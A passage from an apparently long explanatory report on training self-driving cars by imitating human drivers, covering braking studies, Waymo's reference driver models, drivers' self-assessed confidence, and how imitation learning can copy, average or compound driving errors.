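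The rest probably comes from the quality of the records and the kinds of crash they cover. The 68% figure includes many types of crash besides rear-end ones. Investigators rely on witnesses and physical traces such as skid marks, and late or moderate braking may leave no trace. Sarkar and colleagues note that in one study of the same database, the driver's response was "unknown" in over 60% of cases. Crashes serious enough to reach a police database may also include more drivers who really did nothing, since braking makes a crash less severe. The video studies are better evidence about what drivers do when they see a rear-end collision coming, but they provide much less evidence about drivers who never see it.

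### How hard drivers brake

A driver who responds in time can still brake too weakly. Earlier studies reviewed by Markkula and colleagues found that drivers in emergencies often, but not always, brake nearly as hard as the car and road allow. In Markkula and colleagues' own recordings, deceleration typically rose at a roughly constant rate and then levelled off. It rose faster when the danger was more urgent, and in some events it rose in steps.

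In near-crashes, drivers who started braking in more urgent situations tended to reach a higher peak of braking. In crashes there was no clear relationship between urgency and peak braking, perhaps because drivers had already reached the limit of the car, the road or their own willingness to brake. Less than full braking in a near-crash isn't necessarily a fault, because a driver who has already removed the danger has no reason to brake harder. The guideline for classing an event as a near-crash is braking above 0.5 g (4.9 metres per second squared), well below what most cars can manage on a dry road.

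Simulator research in the 1990s found that many drivers hit the brake pedal quickly in an emergency but don't press it hard enough, at least at first. This finding led Mercedes-Benz to introduce the first brake-assist system, which applies full braking force when the driver presses the pedal unusually fast.

The slow build-up lengthens the stopping distance. If braking rises steadily to its maximum over one second, the car travels about as far before stopping as it would if the driver had waited another half second and then braked fully at once. A self-driving car has no foot to move and could brake at full strength much sooner, but if it learned emergency braking by copying people, it would be trained to reproduce the same slow build-up.

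### Hazards that drivers see coming

All of these recordings start when the driver is already in trouble. In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* (2022), Wei, Zhu and colleagues studied an earlier stage by having 35 people drive through a simulated city. Each driver met three visible hazards, such as a car that signalled for three seconds before changing lanes, and three hidden ones, such as a cyclist who rode out from behind a bus. The researchers counted any press of the brake beyond 5% of its range as a response.

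Drivers responded to 85.7% of the hidden hazards but only 66.7% of the visible ones. Speed helps explain the difference, since the drivers without a recorded response had generally been going slowly or had already slowed down, and they passed safely. In the event with the signalling car, for example, those who didn't brake were travelling at 46 km/h on average when it began, while those who did were at 59 km/h when they braked.

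The collision figures, 1.9% for visible hazards and 18.1% for hidden ones, fit this explanation. The researchers counted a crash whenever a driver started braking with less than 1.5 seconds to go, so not all of these were actual collisions. The participants were aged 21 to 32, and people may take more risks in a simulator. Still, the study shows that judging drivers by whether they brake can be misleading, because the best response to a visible hazard may be to ease off the accelerator early, which looks like uneventful driving in a log.

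### A computer model of an attentive driver

Real drivers are hard to use as a standard for judging a self-driving car, because they differ from one another and few have been in any given emergency. Developers therefore use reference driver models, which simulate how an attentive, competent person would respond to a traffic conflict.

Waymo's first such model is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes it as a driver who is sober, awake and looking at the road ahead throughout the conflict. The model's response time is measured from when the other vehicle does something surprising, and it responds sooner if the situation develops quickly. A separate part of the model then carries out the braking or swerving. Waymo acknowledges that nobody drives with such constant attention, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver.

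A newer model covers a driver's whole response, including changes of plan along the way. Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology describe it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026). Waymo uses its version, called ReD ("Reference Driver"), to assess its own cars, and has released the research code for non-commercial use. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an effort to avoid surprise, which here includes anything that conflicts with what the driver wants, such as an approaching collision.

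The simulation repeats the same cycle many times during a conflict:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from its apparent size and looming. Looming below a set threshold has no effect, so the simulated driver misses small speed differences at long range.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane, until the other vehicle starts to break them.
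3. It checks how badly the current plan would turn out on those paths and adds the result to a running total of surprise. Below a threshold, the simulated driver sticks to the plan.
4. Once the total crosses the threshold, it tries out a limited number of new plans. A change between accelerator and brake takes 0.2 seconds, as a stand-in for moving a foot.
5. It picks the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". In these tests, that mostly means balancing the risk of a collision against lost speed, leaving the lane, harsh manoeuvres and thin safety margins. It then carries out the first step of the plan and starts again.

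In one simulated emergency, two cars are travelling at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front brakes hard. Looming takes 0.6 seconds to pass the threshold, surprise builds up for another 0.6, and moving the foot takes 0.2. The simulated driver therefore starts to brake after 1.4 seconds, close to Green's figure for a surprise. The model gives different times for other speeds and gaps.

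### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three scenarios. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two, so the third is the fairest test.

In the first scenario, a car ahead braked. Across 896 simulations, the model took longer to respond when the following gap was larger, much as people did in a published analysis of human experiments. It also braked harder in more urgent situations, as did the drivers in Markkula and colleagues' recordings. The model tended to brake at low speeds and swerve at high speeds, but existing studies of people aren't detailed enough to check properly whether they do the same.

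In the second scenario, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane. The human data came from a simulator at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 drivers for each of three approach angles. When the car crossed steeply, most drivers escaped towards the opposite lane. When it only partly entered their lane, they usually passed it on the shoulder side. At the angle in between, the car headed straight for them and most crashed. The simulated driver behaved similarly, crashing in 82.3% of runs at the middle angle. Its typical response times were also similar, though at the shallowest angle it usually steered at least half a second later than people.

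In the third scenario, a car turned right on red into the path of a driver who had a green light. The human data came from a Canadian simulator study, and the researchers used only each person's first encounter because people learned to expect the turn. Each of the two versions had 26 drivers. Both people and the model usually avoided the other car if it had been waiting at the line, but often crashed if it came through without stopping. Their typical response times differed by no more than about 0.2 seconds. In the harder version, the model crashed slightly less often than people did, perhaps because about a tenth of them collided without visibly reacting.

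This is a good result for a scenario that wasn't used to fit the model, but the scenario included only one other vehicle, which never reacted to the driver. The model's response times also varied less than people's because it used the same settings for everyone.

Tests that removed or relaxed the model's human-like limits showed that these limits caused many of its human-like crashes. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the model responded much faster and avoided every crash in the harder intersection scenario. It also avoided every crash there when it made a single firm prediction of the other car's path instead of many uncertain ones. Letting it evaluate ten times as many plans cut its crash rate at the middle angle of the drifting-car scenario from 82.3% to 51.6%.

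A machine without those limits could do better than the people it learned from, but reacting faster isn't enough on its own. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the simulated driver braked so early in the shallow drifting-car scenario that it came to a stop, could no longer steer away, and usually got hit. Firm predictions worked in these tests, but an early swerve could cause a collision if the oncoming car returned to its own lane.

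### Waymo's cars against NIEON

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2026) tested NIEON and Waymo's driving system in the same simulated emergencies. The simulations reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In 16 conflicts, the simulated car had to respond to someone else's dangerous move.

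| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe and had no effect on the other. Waymo's system had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in all 16 conflicts, which is more informative than the difference of two collisions between them.

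Waymo built both the driving system and the benchmark, and its researchers ran the comparison. That doesn't make the result wrong, but choices about how NIEON brakes or when its response time starts could shift the score in either direction. The results also depend on how accurately the simulations represent the crashes. *Benchmarking AV Safety* reported the same percentages years earlier, so they don't describe Waymo's current software.

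The comparison also leaves out the system's ability to avoid emergencies, which may be its greater advantage. Waymo reports that in earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn. Those cases never became emergencies, so NIEON had nothing to respond to. As with the slower drivers in Wei and colleagues' simulator, the most effective response came before the point where a test of reactions would start.

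### Why recorded emergencies usually end well

A developer looking for human examples of emergency driving would probably use recordings like those from SHRP2. In Sarkar and colleagues' dataset, near-crashes outnumber crashes by about 35 to 1. The ratio is high partly because people escape from most close calls, and partly because of how researchers find and define near-crashes.

An event counts as a near-crash only if it includes a rapid evasive manoeuvre, and researchers find many candidates by searching recordings for sudden changes in speed. A driver who brakes hard and stops just short of another vehicle is therefore included, but one who never notices the vehicle, and avoids hitting it only because it speeds up again, may not be. As a result, the recordings show drivers doing nothing almost only when they crash, and braking mostly when it works. This makes the usual responses look more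 reliable than they are.

Eight crashes also show little about why some responses work and others fail. Suppose drivers who brake late crash in one of every 35 emergencies. A dataset of this size might contain 278 escapes and eight crashes by such drivers. Behaviour cloning ignores outcomes, so it would treat late braking as correct in all 286 emergencies.

The selection can also exclude the best drivers. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have reacted early enough to avoid the danger with mild braking, in which case the event would not have counted as a near-crash. A driver who dropped back to 28 metres before the van stopped would be missing for the same reason, and the ordinary driving logs would contain that demonstration without a label to distinguish it.

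## How drivers' confidence relates to their skill

A driver who leaves a safe gap and one who leaves too short a gap but doesn't crash can look much the same in a driving log. The drivers might be able to tell the difference. A developer could ask them after each trip how confident they had been in their decisions, and give more weight in training to the stretches where they felt confident. This would help only if people are more confident when they are driving well.

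### How drivers rate themselves

The best-known study of how drivers rate themselves is Svenson's *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (1981). Svenson asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to compare their safety or skill with that of the other participants. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the safer half and 93% in the more skilled half. Among the Swedes, the figures were 77% and 69%.

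In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated Svenson's study with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On a scale close to the original, 93% put themselves in the safer half and 91% in the more skilled half. When the scale included the option "average", the figure for skill fell to 78%, so the form of the question explains part of the effect. Even on that scale, 91% rated themselves safer than the middle driver.

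If these volunteers were typical of their states, at least 43 in every 100 wrongly rated themselves in the safer half, but the survey can't identify them. A developer who kept only the drivers who rated themselves in the safer half would discard about 7% of the volunteers.

Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?*, shows that most drivers can be safer than average, which other researchers have said is impossible. This holds if "average" means the mean, because a few drivers have a large share of the crashes. In records of 29,531 Connecticut drivers from the 1930s, 89% had no crash in the first three years. Over the next three years, those drivers averaged 0.101 crashes each, about 11% below the mean of 0.114 for the whole group. Across 11 datasets, the share of drivers who were safer than the mean ranged from about 60% to 90%.

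This only partly answers Svenson, who asked people to place themselves in a ranking, where half must fall below the middle. Elvik's other criticism, that none of the rating studies checked the drivers' own crash records, is harder to answer. The ratings also depend on the circumstances. *Optimism Bias*, a paper on drivers' flattering views of themselves, cites research in which drivers rated their skill and safety lower when they expected to be tested.

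### Self-ratings against test results

A hazard perception test gives a more direct check by measuring how quickly drivers respond to hazards in videos of traffic. In *Older drivers' insight into their hazard perception ability*, Horswill, Anstey and colleagues gave such a test to 307 drivers aged 65 to 96 and found no significant relationship between the drivers' response times and how well they thought they had done. Older participants tended to respond more slowly, but their self-ratings didn't reflect this.

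Horswill, Sullivan and colleagues (2013), in *How realistic are older drivers' ratings of their driving ability?*, also found no significant relationship between self-ratings and test scores. *Are Older Drivers Perceptions Of Their Driving Ability Accurately Reflected In Performance* reports minimal relationships between perceived ability and performance among 98 drivers who took a simulated test. *Confidence in, and self-rating of, driving ability among older drivers* found that neither confidence nor self-rated ability was related to driving performance on real roads or to past adverse events such as crashes. More confident drivers did drive more often and cover more miles.

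These four studies agree, but all of them tested older people, whose skills may have declined faster than their confidence. Younger drivers judged themselves somewhat more accurately in a study by Mynttinen, Sundström and colleagues (2009). They asked 2,739 Finnish and 239 Dutch candidates for a driving licence to assess their own competence in six areas, then compared the answers with the examiners' marks. Between 40% and 50% of the candidates rated themselves realistically, and 30% to 40% overrated themselves. Overrating was more common among those who failed, partly because a candidate with a low mark has more room to overrate. This still makes self-ratings less useful to a developer choosing whose driving to train on, because the drivers most worth filtering out gave the least reliable ratings.

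Drivers who are more confident in how they handle a car may even drive worse in some ways. *Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* (Lajunen, Sullman and Gaygısız, 2022) reports a survey of 1,058 Finns aged 18 to 25. Those who rated their handling skill higher reported more traffic violations but fewer errors. All of these measures were self-reported, so we can't tell whether the confident drivers made fewer errors or just noticed fewer.

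Drivers' confidence can also affect which driving a dataset contains, even if no one uses it as a label. In the study of 307 drivers, self-ratings were related to how much people said they restricted their driving. If unsure drivers stay at home when it snows, recordings of snowy roads will come mostly from confident drivers, whether or not their confidence is justified.

### Skid training

Until the end of the 1980s, Norway required every new driver to take a skid-recovery course. The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014), a position paper that opposes such courses, reports that new drivers had more crashes after the course. It also cites a pooled analysis of six studies of emergency-skills training, which found a 12% higher crash rate among car drivers and a 45% higher rate among ambulance drivers.

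The paper's main explanation is that people lose skills they rarely use but still believe they have them. A driver who once took a skid course may set out on a snowy night when an untrained driver would stay at home. The paper adds that the right response in an emergency is often counterintuitive, and that without a lot of practice, people under pressure may do the wrong thing even when they know it is wrong.

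In an experiment published in 1996, Gregersen tested part of this explanation by randomly dividing 53 learner drivers in Stockholm into two groups. Each group got 30 minutes of training in a car with equipment that simulated a slippery road. The "skill" group's training aimed to make them as good as possible at emergency braking and avoidance, while the "insight" group's aimed to show them that their ability to do this was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the skill group rated their own skill higher than the insight group rated theirs, but a driving test found no difference in actual skill.

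This is good evidence that training can raise drivers' confidence without making them any better. It doesn't show that skills fade while confidence lasts, because a week is too short for that, and a test with 53 people could miss a modest difference in skill.

Later results on skid training are mixed. Finland made it compulsory in 1990, and researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 drivers who had got their licences shortly before or after the change. About three-quarters replied. The researchers found that the course had no effect on accidents on slippery roads, although the International Road Federation cites other Finnish research that found an increase. In a smaller survey, drivers who had taken the course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads.

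Some driving courses don't raise confidence. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) studied 169 Norwegian driving students and found that an anti-skid course tailored to different types of driver had no significant effect on confidence or accident risk. *Effects of higher-order driving skill training*, a study of young, inexperienced drivers, found that training in vehicle handling improved their control of the car on the road without changing their confidence. Training in "higher-order" skills improved hazard perception and lowered confidence, so a developer who gave more weight to confident drivers would have given this group less weight after the training, even though it had become better at spotting hazards.

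*What is the effect of skid courses?*, a summary by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, concludes that short courses in getting out of a skid don't work and may do harm if drivers rely too much on what they think they have learned.

### Experience and near-collisions

Years of driving might be a better guide to emergency skill than a driver's own opinion of it. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors* (Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 people who had held a licence for at least four years with 20 who had never had one. Each drove a simulator for about six hours over six weeks, including half an hour following another car. Half of each group had a collision warning. The researchers counted a near-collision whenever the driver was less than 3.5 seconds from hitting the car ahead at the current closing speed.

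Experience had no significant effect on how soon drivers braked, where they looked or how many near-collisions they had. The novices pressed the brake pedal harder, but without the warning system they tended to come closer to a collision, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Navarro and colleagues suggest that the novices braked less smoothly, perhaps pressing too gently or too hard at first.

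These events were much milder than the emergencies in the SHRP2 recordings. The car ahead sped up and slowed down smoothly between 50 and 80 km/h every 30 seconds, so its deceleration never exceeded about 0.9 metres per second squared, roughly a ninth of the van's in the earlier example of hard braking. The comparison of braking also covers only about 30 people, because some participants had no near-collisions. The comparison therefore can't establish that experience makes no difference in a real emergency. Navarro and colleagues cite a study of urgent braking in which drivers with less than three years' experience reacted more slowly than those with more than five.

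Experience seems to help drivers keep track of their surroundings. *Driving experience and the acquisition of visual information* found that when a hazard appeared, drivers' attention to the edges of their view dropped for only a split second if they were experienced, but for more than two seconds if they were learners.

Drivers' confidence also grows with experience. In Koppel and colleagues' survey, older and more experienced drivers rated themselves safer and more skilled. Nobody knows whether their skill in emergencies had grown as much as their confidence.

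### What drivers can learn from practice

Ordinary driving gives constant feedback on some skills and very little on others. A driver who turns the wheel too far sees the car drift and corrects it within a second, thousands of times a year. But a driver who skips a mirror check or follows eight metres behind a van usually arrives safely, and so gets no sign that it was a mistake.

In an experiment with an instrumented car in normal traffic, ordinary experienced drivers steered and manoeuvred much like trained experts, while novices did worse. But the experienced drivers were often the worst of the three groups at checking mirrors, braking in good time for intersections and keeping a safe distance on the motorway. In these tasks the novices sometimes resembled the experts, perhaps because they still remembered their lessons.

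Emergencies probably give drivers even less useful feedback, though this is an inference from their rarity. A driver may go years between them, and each one is over in seconds. Someone who brakes late and stops just short of a van learns that braking worked this time, but not how often it would work or whether steering would have been better.

Long stretches without an accident may also make drivers more confident. Groeger and Grande, in *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, asked more than 300 drivers to compare their ability with a novice's. Those with more accident-free and penalty-free driving rated their own ability more highly. Their confidence is partly reasonable, since bad drivers crash more often. But a clean record is little evidence of how drivers would handle an emergency if they have never faced one.

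### Signs of confidence in a recording

Developers can't easily ask drivers about every decision in thousands of hours of recordings, so they might look for outward signs of confidence. The most direct evidence comes from Bontje and Zgonnikov's study of left turns, in which 17 people each drove through 100 simulated intersections. At most intersections, the driver had to choose between turning in front of an oncoming car and waiting for it to pass. Drivers pressed a button when they decided, and after the turn they rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5.

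Slower decisions went with lower confidence, but the correlation was only −0.27, so decision time accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. Drivers reported their decisions by pressing a button, which ordinary cars don't have. When Bontje and Zgonnikov compared the button with the accelerator, the decision times from the two were only weakly correlated (0.28), because some drivers started to press the pedal before they could see the oncoming car. In an emergency, a driver may also respond late because the danger took longer to become visible.

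More confident people drove slightly faster through the turn, but individual drivers didn't go measurably faster on the turns where they were more confident. Drivers' paths varied more when they had been less confident in their decision to go. The paper is inconsistent about whether confident drivers cut corners more or less than others, but its measurements imply that they cut them less. Small steering corrections are a more doubtful sign, since Mole (2017) notes that it is unclear how accurately drivers know their own perceptual and motor performance.

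Gaze can show what a driver is attending to, but not how confident the driver is. In Navarro and colleagues' simulator, drivers with the collision warning looked at fewer places during near-collisions but braked later than drivers without it. Neither that study nor the study of left turns used heart rate or sweating to measure confidence. These signals would be hard to interpret in an emergency, because a driver's heart may race whether or not the driver knows what to do.

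Confidence ratings given afterwards have a different weakness, because the driver has already seen the outcome. Bontje and Zgonnikov asked people how sure they had been at the moment of deciding, but the model that best reproduced the answers assumed that drivers kept gathering evidence for another second after the decision. A driver who has just avoided a crash might remember being surer than they were.

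The study of left turns also didn't score decisions as right or wrong. When the gap was larger, drivers were more confident in going and less confident in waiting. That is sensible, but a recording of the drive already contains the gap. In another experiment, 65 people rated their confidence on each item of a hazard perception test. More overconfident people were less accurate but didn't react more slowly. If the researchers calculated overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy, a common method, part of the link with accuracy is automatic, because lower accuracy raises the overconfidence score.

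### A calibration example with invented numbers

No published study appears to have compared drivers' moment-by-moment confidence with how well they drove in both routine traffic and emergencies, so the numbers in this table are invented. They describe 10,000 recorded decisions by drivers who are well calibrated in routine traffic but overconfident in emergencies.

| Invented example | Routine | Emergency | All |
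|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Average stated confidence | 95% | 80% | 94.85% |
| Decisions that were right | 95% | 50% | 94.55% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 0 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Wrong decisions | 495 | 50 | 545 |

Drivers' confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 0.3 percentage points over the whole dataset, so a developer who checked only this average would think the drivers almost perfectly calibrated. The 30-point error in emergencies barely affects the average because emergencies make up only 1% of the decisions.

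Suppose the developer weights each decision by the driver's stated confidence, so that a decision with 80% confidence counts 0.8 times as much as one with full confidence. If the drivers were 80% sure in every emergency, the 50 good responses and the 50 bad ones would all get the same weight, and a network trained on them would be as likely to learn a bad response as it would be without the weights. Emergencies would also fall from 1% of the total training weight to 0.84%, because the drivers were surer in routine traffic.

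To solve this, the developer would have to give good emergency responses more weight than bad ones, not just correct the average. If the developer knew that only half the responses were right and gave each a weight of 0.5, good and bad responses would still count equally. With weights of 0.9 for each good response and 0.1 for each bad one, the average would still be 0.5, but the good responses would carry 90% of the total weight.

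Discarding every decision made with less than 90% confidence would be worse. If the drivers were 95% sure of every routine decision, this rule would keep all 495 routine mistakes and discard every emergency decision, including the 50 good ones.

Drivers might also be surest when they are wrong, perhaps because they trust a skid course they took years ago. Suppose they were 90% sure of their bad emergency responses and 70% sure of their good ones, which still averages 80%. The bad responses would then carry 56% of the weight given to emergency responses. Where the situations looked alike, training would favor the bad response.

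## How faults in the demonstrations become unsafe driving

A network can drive unsafely because it accurately copied a driver's mistake. It can also drive unsafely after learning from good drivers, either because of how training combines their recordings or because the car gets into situations those drivers never encountered. Better demonstrators would prevent only some of these failures.

### Copying a consistent fault

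Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed (13.9 metres per second), t is the response time and a is the deceleration. The inputs below are illustrative. The first row describes a network that has learned from drivers who respond slowly and brake gently, and the last row describes one that has learned from drivers who respond quickly and brake firmly.

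| Response time | Braking | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.5 g | 40 m | 36.5 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 0.8 g | 33 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.75 s | 0.5 g | 30.1 m | 3 km/h |
| 0.75 s | 0.8 g | 23 m | Stops in time |

In this example, halving the response time helps more than braking harder. The car's computer might detect the obstacle in a fraction of a second, but fast detection doesn't help if the network has learned to continue for another 21 metres before braking.

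Training discourages the safer response. Two seconds after the obstacle appears, a car that brakes like the one in the last row is 5.5 metres behind a car that brakes like the one in the first. If all the recorded drivers braked late and gently, the training loss would count those 5.5 metres as an error. More recordings of the same drivers would only make the model copy their braking more accurately. Tesla's rolling stops are probably an example of this on public roads.

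### Averaging inconsistent choices

Now suppose the drivers respond in time but disagree about where to go. Half of them swerve two metres to the left of the obstacle and half swerve two metres to the right. If the network plans to pass at a position x, measured in metres from straight ahead, its average squared error is:

½(x + 2)² + ½(x − 2)² = x² + 4

The error is smallest when x is zero, which means driving straight into the obstacle. That plan has an average error of 4, while either of the swerves that people made has an average error of 8. If 70% of the drivers went right, the plan with the smallest error would be 0.8 metres to the right, which still isn't enough to clear another car. All of these drivers may have chosen well, and the dangerous plan comes only from combining their choices.

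Averaging can also help. *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models* (Jaeger, 2023) points out that models sometimes avoid collisions because they interpolate between different speeds and so slow down. If half the drivers stop at a junction and half keep going, a model that averages their speeds will approach slowly, which may be safer than keeping going.

Developers often give the network a route command, which settles which way to go at a fork but not which side of an obstacle to pass. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) distinguishes choices that a route command resolves from cases where several actions are valid and nobody has labelled them.

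A model that can output several paths avoids averaging a left swerve and a right swerve into a path between them. One design produces a fixed set of candidate paths, each with a probability, so it can include one path to the left and another to the right. A diffusion planner can produce a left swerve on one attempt and a right swerve on another.

Holtz and colleagues compared diffusion planners with planners that give a single answer, using simulated routes. When the plan was a timed path, the single-answer planner completed 51.7% of the routes successfully and the diffusion planner completed 56.2%. Splitting the plan into a path and a separate speed, which also reduces ambiguity, raised these figures to 57.4% and 59.4%. The single-answer planner was slightly better on small training sets, but its progress slowed after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving up to the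 largest set. Both learned from a rule-based program, so the experiment shows how the planners handle ambiguity but not how they handle human faults.

If one driver in ten in the training data swerves into the path of an oncoming lorry, a diffusion planner that accurately reproduces that data will do the same about one time in ten. A planner that generates a new path several times a second could also start steering left and then switch to the right, unless something keeps it to its first choice.

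### Rare situations carry little weight

Ordinary driving dominates training because there is so much of it. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, put the rare, safety-critical events that Waymo collected for its end-to-end dataset at less than 0.03% of daily driving. Suppose that 0.03% of the moments in a training set are rare, and that the network's loss on each is ten times the usual amount. Their share of the total loss is:

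(0.0003 × 10) / (0.0003 × 10 + 0.9997 × 1) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

In a dataset of 1,800 hours, the rare moments would make up 32 minutes. A change to the network that reduced the loss on ordinary moments by 0.4% would lower the total loss even if it doubled the loss on every rare one. A developer would have to multiply the weight of each rare moment by about 333 to make the two groups count equally. Any bad responses in those 32 minutes would also count 333 times as much.

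A low weight doesn't guarantee failure, because a large network may fit the rare moments without doing worse on the rest of the data. But with so few examples, it may memorise them instead of learning a general response. The Fail2Drive benchmark tests for this with 100 paired routes in the CARLA driving simulator, which include 30 unfamiliar objects and 70 new scenarios. According to a September 2026 summary in KE:SAI's *Talks*, leading planners did much worse on the unfamiliar versions. Some had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and ignored new ones.

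A student project at Carnegie Mellon University found something similar in a learned planner called RAP. When the students blocked the road, the planner sometimes steered around the obstacle at low speed but never planned a complete stop. Above 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h), it didn't react to the obstacle. It also ignored small debris, and adding stop signs or speed-limit signs to the scene had almost no effect on its path. Human drivers rarely meet a blocked road at speed, so a shortage of training examples is a plausible cause. The planner may also have failed to recognise the objects the students inserted.

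### Small errors that compound

A self-driving car also encounters situations caused by its own errors. Suppose it steers slightly wrong and ends up half a metre to the left of where any demonstrator drove. Its training data contains no views from that position, so its next decision is less reliable and may take it further off course.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as:

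J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the network's way of choosing actions, and π* is the demonstrator's. J is the expected total cost of a drive with T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the network chooses differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encountered.

T is squared because the network has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining decisions, which may number almost T. In a ten-second drive with ten decisions a second, T is 100. If the network differs from the demonstrator once in a thousand decisions, the last term is 100² × 0.001, or 10, out of a maximum cost of 100. For a twenty-second drive, it is 40. If the network made mistakes at the same low rate wherever it went, and each added at most one unit of cost because a competent driver could quickly correct it, the extra cost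 over ten seconds would be at most 0.1.

The first term, J(π*), is the demonstrator's own cost. If the cost represents danger, this term includes the demonstrator's late braking and tailgating, and it remains even if the network copies perfectly (ε = 0). The bound therefore limits only how much worse the network can be than its demonstrator. It is also a worst-case bound. Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach this quadratic growth, but a car that drifts ten centimetres will often get another chance to correct itself.

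Whether the car recovers from an error depends on what it has learned about recovering, and careful drivers seldom demonstrate that. Someone who always stays within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre provides no example of steering back from a metre away. More hours of the same driving reduce the error rate ε but add no such examples. A less careful driver who drifts and corrects would provide some, along with unwanted examples of drifting.

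Later theorists disagree about how fast errors grow. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the network's total shortfall against its demonstrator can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T². Their result for a consistent demonstrator requires the network to apply the same rule at every step, train with the logarithmic loss used in behaviour cloning, and be able to match the demonstrator exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the network didn't fall further behind its demonstrator on longer tasks, once they adjusted the scores for length.

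Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results depend on matching the demonstrator's exact action, which is feasible for a chess move but not for an action on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. They proved that when both the demonstrator and the network respond smoothly and predictably, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally settles after a disturbance. For illustration, a one-centimetre error that grew by 10% with each decision, at ten decisions a second, would reach 1.2 metres after five seconds.

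Simchowitz and colleagues also designed a simulated system to be difficult to control by imitation. Sending it no commands led to larger errors at first but eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers. This shows that a network can do harm by imitating a good demonstrator almost correctly, though a system designed to be hard is not evidence that cars behave the same way.

They found that plain behaviour cloning avoids most of the compounding if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover situations near the demonstrator's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise proposes collecting exploratory demonstrations. Diffusion planners also helped on the difficult system, even though its demonstrator always made the same choice in the same situation, leaving no ambiguity to resolve.

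Another remedy is action chunking, in which the network plans several actions at once and carries them all out before taking in a new observation. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), this helps mainly because each action depends on an earlier observation, from before the robot had drifted so far from what the demonstrator saw, and not because the network makes fewer decisions. But a car that commits to one second of actions at 50 km/h travels 14 metres before it can react to anything new.

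Developers can also create recovery examples artificially. Holtz and colleagues randomly shifted the camera positions during training so that the network would learn to correct errors that build up as it drives. In another method, DAgger, developers ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the network itself reaches. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of ways to train a model on the consequences of its own actions, notes that this has become much harder with end-to-end systems, because a simulator has to produce realistic sensor images for every new position.

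### When the driver and the car perceive different things

Good driving depends on what the driver can perceive. Suppose a demonstrator drives at 50 km/h on a clear day, and the car later drives the same street in fog, where its cameras can't make out an obstacle more than 15 metres away. Even with a 0.75-second response and braking at 0.8 g, the car would have to slow to 38 km/h to stop within that distance. The demonstrator had no reason to slow down, so the recordings contain no example of slowing for poor visibility.

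*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference in perception the imitation gap. Either the driver or the car can have the advantage. A human driver may hear a horn that a car without microphones can't detect, while the car may have cameras covering the driver's blind spots.

They first isolated the effect in a maze. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was, so it rightly went straight there. The learner could see only a small area around itself and needed to explore, but behaviour cloning didn't teach it to, because the demonstrator never explored. When both had the same view, whether full or limited, behaviour cloning quickly succeeded.

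Their driving experiment used nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings of human driving in six US cities. They trained on about 153,000 scenes in which the car's path crossed another road user's, and tested on 44,097 others. They gave the network one of six views of each scene. For each view, they trained one version by imitation alone and another by imitation plus reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every time step in which the car overlapped another vehicle or was off the road. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the car overlapped another vehicle or left the road at least once.

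| What the network could perceive | Collided: imitation alone | Collided: with penalties | Left the road: imitation alone | Left the road: with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the recording | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Everything, with random errors in its own position (typically 3 m) | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
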